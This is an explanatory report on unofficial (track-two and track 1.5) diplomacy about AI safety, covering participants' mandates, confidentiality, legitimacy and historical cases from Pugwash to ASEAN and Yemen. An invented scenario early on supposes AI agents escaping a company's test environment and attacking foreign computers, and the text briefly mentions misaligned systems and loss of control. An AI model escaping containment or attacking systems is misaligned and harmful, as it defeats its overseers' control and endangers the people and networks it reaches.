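# The legitimacy and influence of track-two diplomacy on AI safety

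## What unofficial diplomacy is and what gives it standing

Track-two diplomacy is unofficial talk between people from countries or groups in conflict, in which nobody speaks for a government. The participants are mostly academics, former officials, retired military officers and business people, and a think tank or university usually brings them together. Track one is official diplomacy between governments. Track 1.5 falls between the two; serving officials join these unofficial dialogues in a personal capacity, alongside outside experts. Since 2019, several unofficial dialogues have discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence.

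Those dangers are the subject of AI safety. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise such meetings, defines AI safety as the challenge of ensuring that advanced AI systems are safe and beneficial, through technical work and through norms, policies and institutions. The guide concentrates on catastrophes from "misaligned" systems, roughly those that pursue aims their makers did not intend. The dialogues themselves also cover criminals or terrorists who might use AI for hacking or biological weapons, and military AI that could lead two countries into a war neither wanted.

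Most of the dialogues are between Americans and Chinese because, according to Guest and his co-authors, the two countries are among the leaders in building powerful AI and their relations are so strained that cooperation on safety is unlikely to arise by itself. There has been little official dialogue. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former US official who now works at Brookings, a Washington think tank, called that attempt "shambolic" in its podcast *From Geneva* (2026). By then, Presidents Trump and Xi had only just announced that official talks would resume. The two sides also have somewhat different concerns. According to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), American officials tend to focus on cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, while Chinese officials tend to focus on the stability of their regime and on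 making their own hardware.

### One meeting, three ways

Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined the term "track two" in 1981, in an article he co-wrote for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Twenty-five years later, he recalled in *Track Two Diplomacy* that he had first defined it "rather simply", as unofficial and unstructured contact based on the hope that people respond to good will. In 1987 he gave a stricter definition. He wrote that track two is no substitute for official relations, but that it helps leaders by exploring solutions out of public view and without formal bargaining, and by educating public opinion so that leaders can more safely take risks for peace. Educating the public is hard to combine with talks that depend on privacy.

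An invented case illustrates how the tracks differ. Two rival countries worry about AI agents breaking out of a company's test environment and attacking computers abroad. Someone proposes that each country warn the other within a day of any escape.

In a track-one meeting, foreign ministries send delegations with instructions. If the head of a delegation mentions a one-day deadline, she is stating her government's position and the other side will hold her to it, so she avoids thinking aloud. Any text the two delegations sign commits both governments.

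In a track 1.5 meeting, the same diplomat sits among professors and engineers, and everyone understands that she speaks for herself. She can ask what the other side would think of a one-day deadline. If the answer is discouraging, her government can drop the idea without ever having proposed it. The United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* describes this use of the format as a way to get feedback on "trial balloon" ideas before they enter the official process.

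In the track-two version, the diplomat does not attend. A retired ambassador, a lawyer and two computer scientists from each country spend the two days on questions that an official delegation would not have had time for: what counts as an escape, who answers an emergency call in the middle of the night, and whether a warning would reveal a company's secrets. They may write a joint proposal, which is not binding and has an effect only if someone in either government takes it up.

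Some meetings fit these descriptions better than others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, gives a clear example of track 1.5 in a US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019 and mixed think-tank experts and retired officials with serving civilian and military ones. But a USIP handbook on track two does not distinguish between officials and unofficial people. A meeting can also be close to track one for one delegation and close to track two for the other. In August 2026 the Asia Society, an American non-profit, co-hosted a "Track 1.5 Dialogue" in Beijing with the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, a report in Chinese state media, lists officials from Chinese government departments and local governments among the participants, and describes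 the Americans as figures from "strategic and business circles".

Peter Jones, in *What Is Track Two Diplomacy?*, the opening chapter of his book on the practice, thinks "diplomacy" was probably an unfortunate choice of word, because only people who officially represent a country are diplomats. Officials have long defended that distinction. Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799, after a private citizen named Logan had travelled to Paris to discuss relations between the United States and France. Under the act, any citizen who, without authority, deals with a foreign government to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States can be fined or imprisoned for up to three years.

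### Who sends a participant

A participant's mandate is what they may say or agree to, and on whose authority. In official (track-one) talks, the mandate comes from a government. In unofficial talks, people attend "in a personal capacity", which means their words commit neither their government nor their employer. The phrase doesn't specify who chose the participant, who approved the trip, or who expects a report afterwards. These arrangements differ so much that participants in the same meeting can honestly use the phrase to mean different things.

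Jargad (2025), in *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era*, describes China's research institutes as controlled spaces for expertise, where the party seeks specialist advice but keeps it within ideological bounds. The party also expects scholars to present China well abroad, including at track-two meetings. The Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* describes some of these controls, drawing on 2018 interviews with seventeen analysts at eleven American think tanks. The analysts reported that Chinese institutions needed central approval for the topics and foreign guests of any dialogue they hosted, and that new rules generally limited scholars to one foreign trip a year. A Chinese scholar told one analyst that a report is written after every meeting with an American expert. Another analyst had moved away from track two because he heard little "beyond the Xi Catechism".

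Those complaints come from one side and are eight years old. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, told NPR that the AI discussions she joined in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 were "very substantive". Jargad, writing for an Indian readership, adds that even a set narrative is worth hearing, because foreigners can learn from it what the party-state cares about and it can carry signals when official relations are tense. Scholars under tight control are unlikely to offer new ideas, but they are a fairly good source on what Beijing will tolerate.

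Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, is in nearly the opposite position. He takes part in track-two talks on military AI, and though he holds no office and can promise nothing, he knows from his career how Pentagon officials think. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, made the general point on the Brookings podcast when he said "we are not the government". The danger is that listeners will read too much into what participants say. Guest and his co-authors expect that closer government ties on the Chinese side will affect how others interpret Chinese participants. Chinese listeners could presumably make the same mistake and take a retired American officer's opinion for a message from Washington.

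An engineer from an AI company might agree in a track-two meeting that companies should delay a risky release, but her own company may release next month without asking her. Guest and colleagues therefore advise organisers to make sure participants know how little influence some of them have over their employers. Otherwise, others may mistake a personal view for a pledge and feel cheated. Her employer also has reasons not to let her attend. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which also published Guest's guide, warns that such talks could spread knowledge of how to build systems with offensive uses and unintentionally disclose capabilities.

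### How talk leaves the room

An unofficial dialogue can matter only through transfer, which is the movement of ideas, information or people from the dialogue into official policy or public opinion. USIP lists confidential briefings and memos as ways to reach officials, and speeches, op-eds and interviews as ways to reach everyone else. Montville regarded transfer as an unsolved problem. He observed that adversaries who meet for years often come to trust one another, but he had no ready way to pass that trust on to their leaders, or to publics who had never met the other side.

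Governments also bring ideas to the dialogues. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council when talks between the American and Chinese militaries stopped in 2022. She told NPR that her side "floated some ideas" in track-two meetings about how the talks might resume, then returned to formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks in 2023. This is good evidence that officials find such meetings useful. But the militaries might have resumed talks anyway, so it is weaker evidence of influence, meaning a change in what governments or companies think or do that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the dialogue.

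Deniability, a government's ability to disown what people said in an unofficial dialogue, made the manoeuvre safe. Edelman considers this a main attraction, because ideas can come up while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. The drawback for participants is that a government can drop a good idea as easily as it can disown a bad one.

Confidentiality protects the individuals who take part, much as deniability protects their governments. The usual standard is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it. Participants may use the information they receive, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. In the invented meeting, the lawyer could tell her ministry that a participant from the other side favoured a one-day deadline, but not that it was the retired ambassador. Organisers who want something stricter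 can put the meeting off the record altogether.

Many closed meetings still end with a readout, a public summary or joint statement. One example is the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which followed four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing and names the members of both delegations. Guest and his co-authors see a particular use for readouts in AI, where each side may neglect safety because it assumes the other would never reciprocate. A joint statement shows each side that experts on the other side share the worry. Sacks, however, values track-two talks partly because participants feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. If they know a text will be published, some will start negotiating over it.

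### Who accepts a dialogue, and why

Legitimacy here means that a given audience accepts the right of a dialogue and its participants to be heard on the matter. It can rest on four grounds, and a dialogue that is strong on one may lack another entirely.

Government consent is the most practical source of standing for track-two talks. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a US-China economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told NPR that such talks need some government support on both sides to work. Consent gives a dialogue access, but too much of it makes the dialogue look like an arm of the state. Writers on the subject call this tension the autonomy dilemma.

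Unofficial diplomacy also draws standing from expertise. Edelman said that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies" of every question, and that outsiders need better ideas than diplomats because they can never claim better access. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that most participants in recent track-two talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few from science or industry, and that the talks risked narrowing to geopolitics as a result. They wanted researchers who could work on testing methods and safety benchmarks, and hoped that such people would also make the talks less political.

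Representing the people affected is a separate claim to standing, and adding more scientists would not establish it. A dozen engineers from two countries have no authority from the people elsewhere who will live with what those countries build. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 2026, Edelman noticed that poorer countries felt this strongly and saw themselves, in his words, as "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI".

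The last source of standing is fair procedure, which depends on who paid, who chose the participants, who chaired, and whether everyone could shape the result. Guest and his co-authors recommend funders who have no party affiliation and aren't known as hawkish or dovish, participants who disagree about the rival country, chairs who are open about their motives, and a venue such as Singapore or Switzerland that has fairly good relations with both sides.

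Governments, legislatures, the press, other researchers and the general public all apply these tests, and they apply them differently. The Hoover Institution recounts a 2018 episode that shows how their judgements can conflict. An American think tank had invited the head of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese research institute that says it is independent of direct government control. Senator Marco Rubio publicly asked in a letter why nobody had publicised the man's work with the United Front Work Department, a Communist Party body. *Foreign Policy* ran an article about the letter, and the scholar stayed away, although the hosts had planned to mention the connection at the event. He later spoke at another American think tank, which did not note the affiliation, and no member of Congress objected. Whether the objection had any force seems to have depended on who happened to be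 paying attention. The same connection that led Rubio to question the invitation gives an analyst who wants to know the party's thinking a reason to listen.

Secrecy divides the audiences similarly. It reassures participants and their governments, while journalists and voters may wonder what is being hidden. Guest and colleagues concede that confidentiality can damage accountability, but still favour the Chatham House Rule for expert talks on AI. They are less sure about hiding the guest list. Hiding names lowers the political risk of attending, but it also denies participants public credit for working on safety, and they think organisers could not and should not keep the names from governments. They also warn that outsiders may see meetings between Americans and Chinese as improper dealings with an adversary, and that officials may see them as unauthorised foreign policy, which is the old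 suspicion behind the Logan Act.

Choosing participants creates a conflict peculiar to technology. Xu and Sun want more participants who understand how advanced AI systems work. Those people could also reveal the most sensitive information, so an employer or a security official has reason to object to the same people whom fellow researchers would most like to see invited.

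## How earlier dialogues in the Middle East and Asia reached governments

Organisers and funders often say that unofficial dialogues work by building trust. Christian Ruhl, who leads work on catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises philanthropists, thinks such claims are usually too vague to judge because they don't explain how trust among a few dozen people changes what a state does. In Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, he drew on published research and interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers to describe seven ways this could happen. He does not claim to have proved that dialogues work in these ways. Founders Pledge has an interest in the question because it has made or advised on grants to several dialogues, including two between Americans and Chinese on AI.

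Ruhl chose not to rely on "intergroup contact theory", which many organisers cite. It holds that people who meet members of another group become less prejudiced against them. Psychologists developed it from studies of race, for example by putting Black and White students in the same dormitory room. A 2006 review of many such studies found an average correlation of –0.215 between contact and prejudice, which means that contact accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Ruhl accepts that the effect may be real but doubts that it applies to states, which often quarrel because their interests conflict. He also sees no clear way for a few participants' change of heart to change a nation's attitude.

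### Seven pathways and the evidence for each

After President Nixon renounced biological weapons, some Soviet officials suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet bioweapons programme, wrote that they took continuing defensive work at Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory, as a sign of a hidden offensive programme. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ruhl thinks that information from contact between experts might have removed the suspicion, though nobody can check that now.

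Participants can learn from one another even when the other side is lying or reading a prepared statement, because they also see who attends, who defers to whom and which proposals make people uncomfortable. Evidence of this learning would be a government assessment that became more accurate after a meeting, since friendly words in the meeting are not enough. At nuclear talks organised by the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, Chinese delegates said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. That counts as influence only if someone in Washington had reason to believe them and revised a judgement or a plan.

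Dialogues can also solve problems that governments have no time for. Ruhl calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", adapting a theory that lobbyists often do research for legislators who already agree with them. Similarly, outside experts can work out definitions, legal questions and technical details for diplomats who want an agreement but lack the staff to prepare one. When a dialogue has influenced governments this way, an official text should contain wording or a technical device that the participants had put in writing earlier.

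The next two pathways overlap. A dialogue can train experts whom governments later recruit, and it can contribute directly to official talks. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist, ran private meetings between Israelis and Palestinians that are often listed among those that helped prepare for the Oslo Accords. He thought such meetings could produce future negotiators, proposals and a political climate in which negotiation was possible. Researchers can look for the negotiators on delegation lists and for the proposals in drafts, but it is much harder to attribute a change in political climate to a few meetings.

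Some dialogues may preserve work through a change of government. Ruhl imagines an American president who favours talks losing an election to someone who does not. Officials who have just lost their jobs join the unofficial meetings, which continue, and four years later the participants pass their results to a more receptive administration. To show that this had happened, an organiser would need records of meetings held throughout the gap and evidence that a later government started from their results.

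Ruhl's favourite pathway is the sixth, raising the importance of an issue. Officials are busy with urgent business, and a dialogue can alert influential people in two countries to a more distant danger at the same time. It can do so in China, where foreign donors cannot easily fund policy work. A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. If a dialogue succeeded, a new subject would appear in speeches, budgets or official agendas soon after participants had briefed their governments. This would be much weaker evidence of success for AI, which is already in the news every day.

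The last pathway is a channel for messages in a crisis, which Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy* describes as an extra way to manage and calm an emergency. Evidence for this pathway would be a message sent during an actual crisis that officials on the receiving side remember using. The record from South Asia and the Middle East is discouraging. Kaye's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2005) reports that fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 disrupted unofficial dialogues, and that organisers postponed several Middle Eastern meetings when violence broke out between Israelis and Palestinians in the autumn of 2000. These interruptions came when people most needed to talk, though participants may still have telephoned one another.

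### Three stages, with few arrivals at the last

Dalia Dassa Kaye, a political scientist, compared security dialogues in the Middle East and Asia, partly through interviews with participants in 2001. Like Ruhl, she did not think adversaries have to like each other to cooperate. France began to cooperate with Germany after the Second World War because French leaders thought it served their national interest, and warmer feelings followed only decades later. She therefore looked for changes in what people expected to gain by cooperating. Most of the dialogues she studied were "soft" track two, in which participants exchanged views without trying to draft an agreement for their governments.

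Kaye divides such dialogues into three stages, which she expects to come largely in order. In the first, socialisation, outside experts teach a small group of well-connected people ideas about security. In the Middle East and Asia, the lessons included how to verify an arms agreement and why a country might warn its neighbour before moving troops. Few people in either region knew much about arms control before the 1990s, but by 2005 both had large communities of people who did. Kaye found the most evidence for this stage.

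Learning about an adversary did not always help. An Israeli academic who met Iranians came away more aware of their fear of an Israeli attack, and thought it genuine. Another Israeli came to believe, after meeting a Syrian, that nobody could bridge the gap between their countries.

In the second stage, which Kaye calls filtering, local people adapt the imported ideas until they no longer seem foreign, then take them to parliaments, newspapers, universities and citizens' groups. Signs of filtering include joint papers, new regional institutes and projects that local people start themselves. South Asia had several of these signs. Indians and Pakistanis in the Neemrana dialogue wrote a paper on options for Kashmir, which their governments received, and a regional summer school taught arms control to young strategists, officials and journalists.

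Kaye found much less influence on governments in the Middle East. One promising Egyptian-sponsored group brought together Egyptians, Israelis and Jordanians to discuss nuclear weapons. Israeli officials suspected Egypt of using it to turn Israeli academics against their own government, and Israel tried to persuade the United States to stop funding it. The participants came from influential institutes, but this did not protect them once Israel had decided that the meetings were a political manoeuvre.

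Transmission, the last stage, is a real change in policy, such as a new military doctrine, a smaller defence budget or an arms control agreement. It needs what Kaye calls a "mentor", an official who has the power to adopt an idea and finds it politically useful. Neither region had reached this stage, although ideas from unofficial meetings had contributed to some smaller measures in the official talks between India and Pakistan.

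Kaye found a few cases of more direct influence. The best example is a dispute between India and Bangladesh over the Farakka Barrage, a dam on the Ganges. I.K. Gujral took part in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries and later became India's foreign minister, then its prime minister. S.A.M.S. Kibria, who had attended the first two rounds for Bangladesh, became its finance minister. The governments settled the dispute in the Ganges Water Treaty. A scholar of the region whom Kaye cites gives much of the credit to dialogue participants taking office, but calls such influence rare in South Asia.

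The evidence for two Middle Eastern examples is weaker. An American participant told Kaye that Amr Moussa, Egypt's foreign minister, spoke about a regional security system at the United Nations in 1997 after hearing about the idea from members of an unofficial project. A Jordanian told her that a study he had written with an Israeli influenced senior officials, including King Hussein, and eventually the security section of the peace treaty between their countries. He was well placed to know, but he was describing the success of his own work.

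Kaye found obstacles at every level. Some meetings were full of officials who repeated their government's position for fear of trouble at home. Others attracted independent people who were open to new ideas but had little influence, so that, in her words, "the converted are essentially talking to the converted". Participants who did change their minds had to persuade a public that had lived through wars. News leaks had ended some dialogues and put careers at risk, so organisers had good reason to keep quiet. But a secret idea cannot win public support, and Kaye doubts that policy will shift much without it.

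### Water and Jerusalem

Cuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, took a narrower sample than Kaye and traced its influence on the negotiations. She compared four unofficial initiatives between Israelis and Palestinians, some on water and some on Jerusalem. She found strong similarities between the two issues, although one might expect unofficial work on water to influence negotiations much more. Engineers can measure a water supply and work out ways to share it, while Jerusalem raises questions of religion and sovereignty that no expert can settle.

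In both regions, the organisers relied mainly on influential people to carry ideas to the negotiators. The initiatives did more for the process of negotiation, including what negotiators knew about a problem and about each other, than for what they agreed. For example, a negotiator might learn from an unofficial workshop why the other side keeps rejecting a certain map, and bargain more sensibly as a result, even if none of the workshop's proposals end up in a treaty.

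Cuhadar observed successful transfer to an outcome once. In that case, the organisers had carried out their transfer strategies well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will for a deal. Organisers control only the first condition. A single success cannot show which condition mattered most or whether all three were necessary, but it does explain how a dialogue can be well run and still not affect the outcome.

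She also identified a barrier she calls asymmetrical transfer, in which people and ideas reach one side's negotiating team more than the other's. Suppose two Israeli hydrologists leave a workshop to advise their delegation, while their Palestinian colleagues go back to teaching. The Israeli delegation then arrives with a joint proposal that it understands, but the Palestinian delegation sees it as an Israeli one. A similar problem could arise in talks between Americans and Chinese, where scholars on one side may have to report to their government after every meeting, while those on the other may struggle to find an official who will listen.

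### The price of access in Southeast Asia

In the dialogues Kaye studied, the participants most open to new ideas often had little influence on their governments. Southeast Asia had the opposite problem. ASEAN-ISIS, the unofficial partner of the regional association of states, ASEAN, was by 2000 a network of eight research institutes from Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. From 1993 its representatives met ASEAN's foreign ministers every year, regular access that few unofficial bodies have had.

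Herman Kraft argued in a 2000 essay, "The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia", that this access reduced the institutes' independence. Ball and Kwa (2010) reprinted the essay, with a postscript by Kraft, in *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*. In his account, ministers listened to the network's institutes, and a recommendation from them helped bring about the ASEAN Regional Forum, an official body where governments from across the Asia-Pacific discuss security. To keep that influence, the institutes had to stay on good terms with the ministers. Governments gave money and political backing to unofficial work as long as it supported their policies, and could withdraw both. Some of the institutes that joined later were themselves government agencies, and their staff tended to behave like government representatives.

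The drawback became clear in 1997, when Hun Sen seized full power in Cambodia shortly before the country was due to join ASEAN. Some members of the network drafted a statement criticising the coup. Others objected that it would break ASEAN's rule against interfering in a member's internal affairs, and the network never issued it, though copies reached some foreign ministers' desks. The institutes could still tell governments something unwelcome in private, but not under their own name, and the public never heard that they had disagreed.

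Kraft also feared that this caution would reduce outsiders to supplying information and analysis. Governments consult outsiders partly to hear ideas that officials have missed, and outsiders have less and less to offer if they propose only what they expect officials to accept. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 seemed to support his view. It threatened the livelihoods of millions of people, but the networks had focused mostly on the security of states and had little to say about it.

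The same pressures shaped the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), which research institutes from ten countries agreed to create in 1992 and launched the following year. Its founders wanted a place to discuss regional security with China, and thought an unofficial body would be a safe setting for discussing relations between China and Taiwan. China agreed to join only if the council never discussed that subject or admitted a committee from Taiwan, and the other members accepted. In November 2009, the Chinese committee presented terms for scholars from Taiwan to attend the council's general conference, including a list of approved names. Kraft saw this as some progress, since the scholars could now attend, but also as proof that the dilemma remained.

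A CSCAP working group defined "preventive diplomacy", roughly the steps that keep a dispute from turning into a conflict, and developed principles for using it. The ASEAN Regional Forum adopted the definition and principles in 2001. By 2007 Indonesian officials were proposing that the two bodies' technical groups meet back to back, so that officials and outsiders could exchange ideas more easily.

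Scholars have disagreed about how much influence this shows. Sheldon Simon (2002) called CSCAP a "fine exemplar" of track two and listed several recommendations that officials had taken up, including some on managing the oceans. He also noticed that its experts tended to limit their thinking to what they believed governments would accept, and often put national loyalty ahead of scholarly judgement. Brian Job (2003) gave track two more credit, saying it had persuaded Asian governments to see their interests differently and to accept the principle of cooperative security. But in Ball and Kwa's collection, nine years after the forum adopted its definition of preventive diplomacy, Ralph Cossa was still urging it to "put words into action". CSCAP clearly influenced official documents, but there is much less evidence that it changed governments' actions.

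Kraft contrasted these networks with "track three", the meetings of activists and non-governmental organisations that criticised governments over human rights, East Timor and globalisation. Distance from government let the activists speak freely, but few people with power listened, and their groups often split over priorities. Kraft suggested that the institutes carry activists' ideas to officials and, in exchange, recover some independence of mind. Many activists hesitated because they thought attending might lend respectability to an agenda they could not change.

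### Yemen and Syria

Access is of little use if there is no official negotiation to influence. *Transfer 2.0* (2020), by Cuhadar and Thania Paffenholz, extended the study of transfer from small workshops to consultative bodies, national dialogues and peace commissions. Paffenholz and Hashem then examined how transfer worked during the wars in Yemen and Syria in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (2022). For Inclusive Peace, a research organisation in Geneva, they held 28 interviews with 31 people who had taken part in, organised or funded official and unofficial talks, and tested their findings in two workshops with another 25 participants.

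Several interviewees recalled cases in which a dialogue's results reached officials, but few could describe them in detail, and some doubted that they had made any difference. A Syrian expert recalled a group that met twice and gave its recommendations to the UN's special envoy, who passed them to the government and the opposition. Nobody told the group what happened after that, but the expert guessed that the government had "binned" the recommendations.

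Paffenholz and Hashem sort the obstacles under ten headings, starting with the stalled official talks. The warring parties often had no interest in unofficial work, and many participants felt that the UN and foreign governments were only slightly more interested. Some consultations were held mainly for show. Donors funded projects intermittently and stuck to old plans when conditions changed, organisers failed to coordinate, and ideas reached officials in a form they could not use. Women and other marginalised groups faced exclusion. Participants risked threats and attacks on their reputations, and women especially suffered harassment that could extend to their families. The remaining obstacle was a lack of legitimacy.

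That last problem affected both the unofficial participants and the official process. One interviewee dismissed some of the Syrians in early meetings as "low-hanging fruit in the diaspora", whom organisers had chosen because they were easy to reach and spoke English. Another asked whether sending ideas to the official committee on a new Syrian constitution would lend it legitimacy, and whether people in unofficial work wanted to do that. Outsiders may decline to advise an official body because their advice can add to its standing.

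Accounts differ sharply on how much influence a group of Yemeni women had at the 2018 peace talks near Stockholm, where the UN's envoy for Yemen consulted them. One interviewee said the women were there for photographs and were kept out of the room where the parties met. But a member of the group remembered meeting the envoy every morning before the negotiations and making concrete suggestions, and another attendee said that parts of the resulting road map came directly from the women's recommendations. Both accounts could be true, since the women could have influenced the envoy without being in the room. However, UN Women, the agency that commissioned the study, had also helped set up the group, and neither account comes with a document that would settle the question.

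The firmer evidence comes from Syria. In 2021, the UN's envoy mentioned the Women's Advisory Board, which advises his office, in every briefing to the Security Council. Women had won nearly 30 per cent of the seats on the constitutional committee in 2019. Paffenholz and Hashem credit women activists and the board, but note that the envoy's office had also made women's participation a priority. It is hard to separate the board's effect on the number of seats from the envoy's.

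They conclude that it may be futile to keep pushing ideas towards stalled official talks. Not every participant wanted to do this. Some valued meetings unconnected to the official process, because people could discuss things there that they would otherwise have avoided.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Israelis and Palestinians have held many unofficial dialogues, but de Vries and Maoz observe in *Tracking for peace* that researchers have rarely examined their effect on political reality. Secrecy is one reason. Some organisers discussed their programmes with Paffenholz and Hashem but would not let them quote or summarise what they said. Organisers also lack information, because they are usually absent when officials decide what to do with an idea. The officials may prefer not to reveal where an idea came from, because crediting a professor from the other side would not help a minister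 sell an agreement at home.

The people who do talk often have a reason to exaggerate, because dialogues compete for grants and donors ask for results. Ruhl warns that self-promotion makes some of the best-known claims hard to evaluate. Other participants stay silent about real achievements to protect colleagues. One person interviewed about Yemen and Syria warned that monitoring results must not put anyone in danger.

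Official work usually goes on alongside unofficial dialogue. An idea may pass through a ministry, a university and two unofficial meetings before it appears in a treaty, and by then nobody can say with confidence whose it was. Officials sometimes ask unofficial participants to try out an idea on the other side. If that idea later becomes policy, the dialogue passed it on and perhaps showed that it was acceptable, but did not produce it.

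Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened without the dialogue. Tobias Böhmelt tried to get around this with statistics on attempts to mediate conflicts, and found that official mediation combined with unofficial efforts was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. Ruhl considers this weak evidence because the two groups of conflicts probably differed from the start. For example, governments that are ready to compromise may be more willing to let their citizens meet, and their readiness could explain both the meetings and the success.

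Perfect proof is therefore too much to ask for, but four checks can separate the stronger claims from the weaker ones:

1. Dates. Did participants discuss the idea before officials adopted it, and was the interval short enough for the discussion to have mattered?
2. A named carrier. Which person or document took the idea from the meeting to someone who could act on it?
3. Official acknowledgement. Has an official, or an official text, confirmed the connection?
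4. Rival explanations. What else could have produced the same result, and would it have done so just as soon?

The Ganges treaty does well on the first two criteria, since the dialogue came before the settlement and Gujral and Kibria are the kind of carriers to look for. The third is less certain because a scholar, rather than either government, credits the dialogue. On the fourth, both men reached office through changes of government, which may have made a settlement easier whether or not they had met before. The dialogue probably helped, but how much is unknown.

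Kraft counts the recommendation from ASEAN-ISIS as a factor in the creation of the ASEAN Regional Forum, which is plausible given the institutes' access to ministers. Maria Consuelo Ortuoste attributes the forum to three factors, including the end of the Cold War, which created both a need and an opportunity for a regional body, and the combined contribution of track-two meetings and individual states, which included ideas for what the body should do. On her account, Asian governments might well have set up some kind of forum anyway, and the institutes may have influenced its form or timing.

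Timing is a stronger check on a claim of influence than official acknowledgement. If officials had already adopted an idea before the participants first discussed it, the dialogue did not produce it, even if many people praise the meeting. A lack of acknowledgement leaves the claim unproven but does not count heavily against it, because officials who agreed to a confidential dialogue may have promised not to mention it.

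## The Pugwash and Asilomar conferences

Guest and colleagues looked for past meetings with lessons for organisers of AI dialogues and chose three. One was a recent series of workshops on AI ethics. The other two were meetings of scientists about older technologies: the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Pugwash is closer to the AI dialogues between Americans and Chinese because its participants also came from rival powers.

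### Scientists who represented "nobody but ourselves"

In July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that he had signed with ten scientists, including Albert Einstein. It warned that hydrogen bombs endangered the human race and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Two years later, twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton, who had a house there, paid for the meeting.

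According to *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a collection of essays by historians, a small committee decided whom to invite. Its members were at first mostly physicists from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. They read one another's papers beforehand, argued under the Chatham House Rule, and kept talking at banquets, picnics and concerts. The committee also set aside small rooms for private talks.

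The Pugwash organisers claimed that scientists could put national loyalty aside, at least for a few days, because they were trained to weigh evidence impartially. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist and Pugwash's secretary general until 1973, said that participants came "representing nobody but ourselves". The historians Kraft and Sachse call this a myth and think the leaders mostly knew it. Participants took national positions at every meeting, especially during a crisis. But Kraft and Sachse also think the myth was useful, because it gave people a reason to come and perhaps enough goodwill to return after a bad quarrel.

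The claim fitted the Soviet participants least well. Fabian Lüscher, who wrote the book's chapter on them, found that the Communist Party's leadership approved each member of the 1957 delegation, which consisted of three scientists and a translator who was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Before the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of instructions to press for an end to nuclear tests and to remind everyone of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched a few months earlier. At the third conference, in Austria, the head of the delegation, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, read out a telegram from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Some Western scientists took it as proof that their Soviet colleagues merely repeated the government's position. Topchiev told his superiors that he had persuaded these scientists that the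 telegram showed how much influence Soviet scientists had.

There was some truth in that. At Lac Beauport the American physicist Leo Szilard had suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists hold private talks on disarmament. Topchiev and two leaders of the Soviet nuclear programme took the idea to Khrushchev, and the party leadership approved it about ten weeks after the conference. The talks did not take place that year, but Lüscher reports that the idea fared much better when it came up again in 1960.

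The American scientists could speak more freely than their Soviet counterparts but had more trouble getting officials to listen. In March 1960 Eugene Rabinowitch, the biophysicist who led the American group, tried to interest President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, who told him he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences". The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength", because the Soviet state controlled its scientists more tightly but also gave them easier access to its leaders.

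### Eaton's money and the charge of communism

The Soviet government tried to use Pugwash for propaganda from the start. A month after the first conference, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko urged the party to exploit scientists' growing opposition to nuclear tests, and the party ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash. American critics who suspected this were right about Moscow's intentions, but many of them also treated the American participants as dupes or sympathisers.

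Eaton made those accusations easier to believe. He had made a fortune in railways, steel and coal, and thought trade between the United States and the Soviet Union mattered more than their ideological quarrel. He entertained Khrushchev in 1959 and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet government in 1960. That year Rabinowitch and two colleagues published a letter about their relations with him, and the American group soon decided to stop taking his money.

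Paul Rubinson, who wrote the chapter on the United States, used the group's accounts to show how this affected its funding. In 1963 the group approached about thirty foundations. Fifteen refused or did not reply, and seven of the nine still considering the request later turned it down. Harrison Brown, one of the group's leaders, described the larger foundations as "jittery and reluctant to help". The group thought it needed $50,000 a year but usually managed on about half that, much of it spent on travel. By 1967 it was so short of money that it asked Eaton for $10,000.

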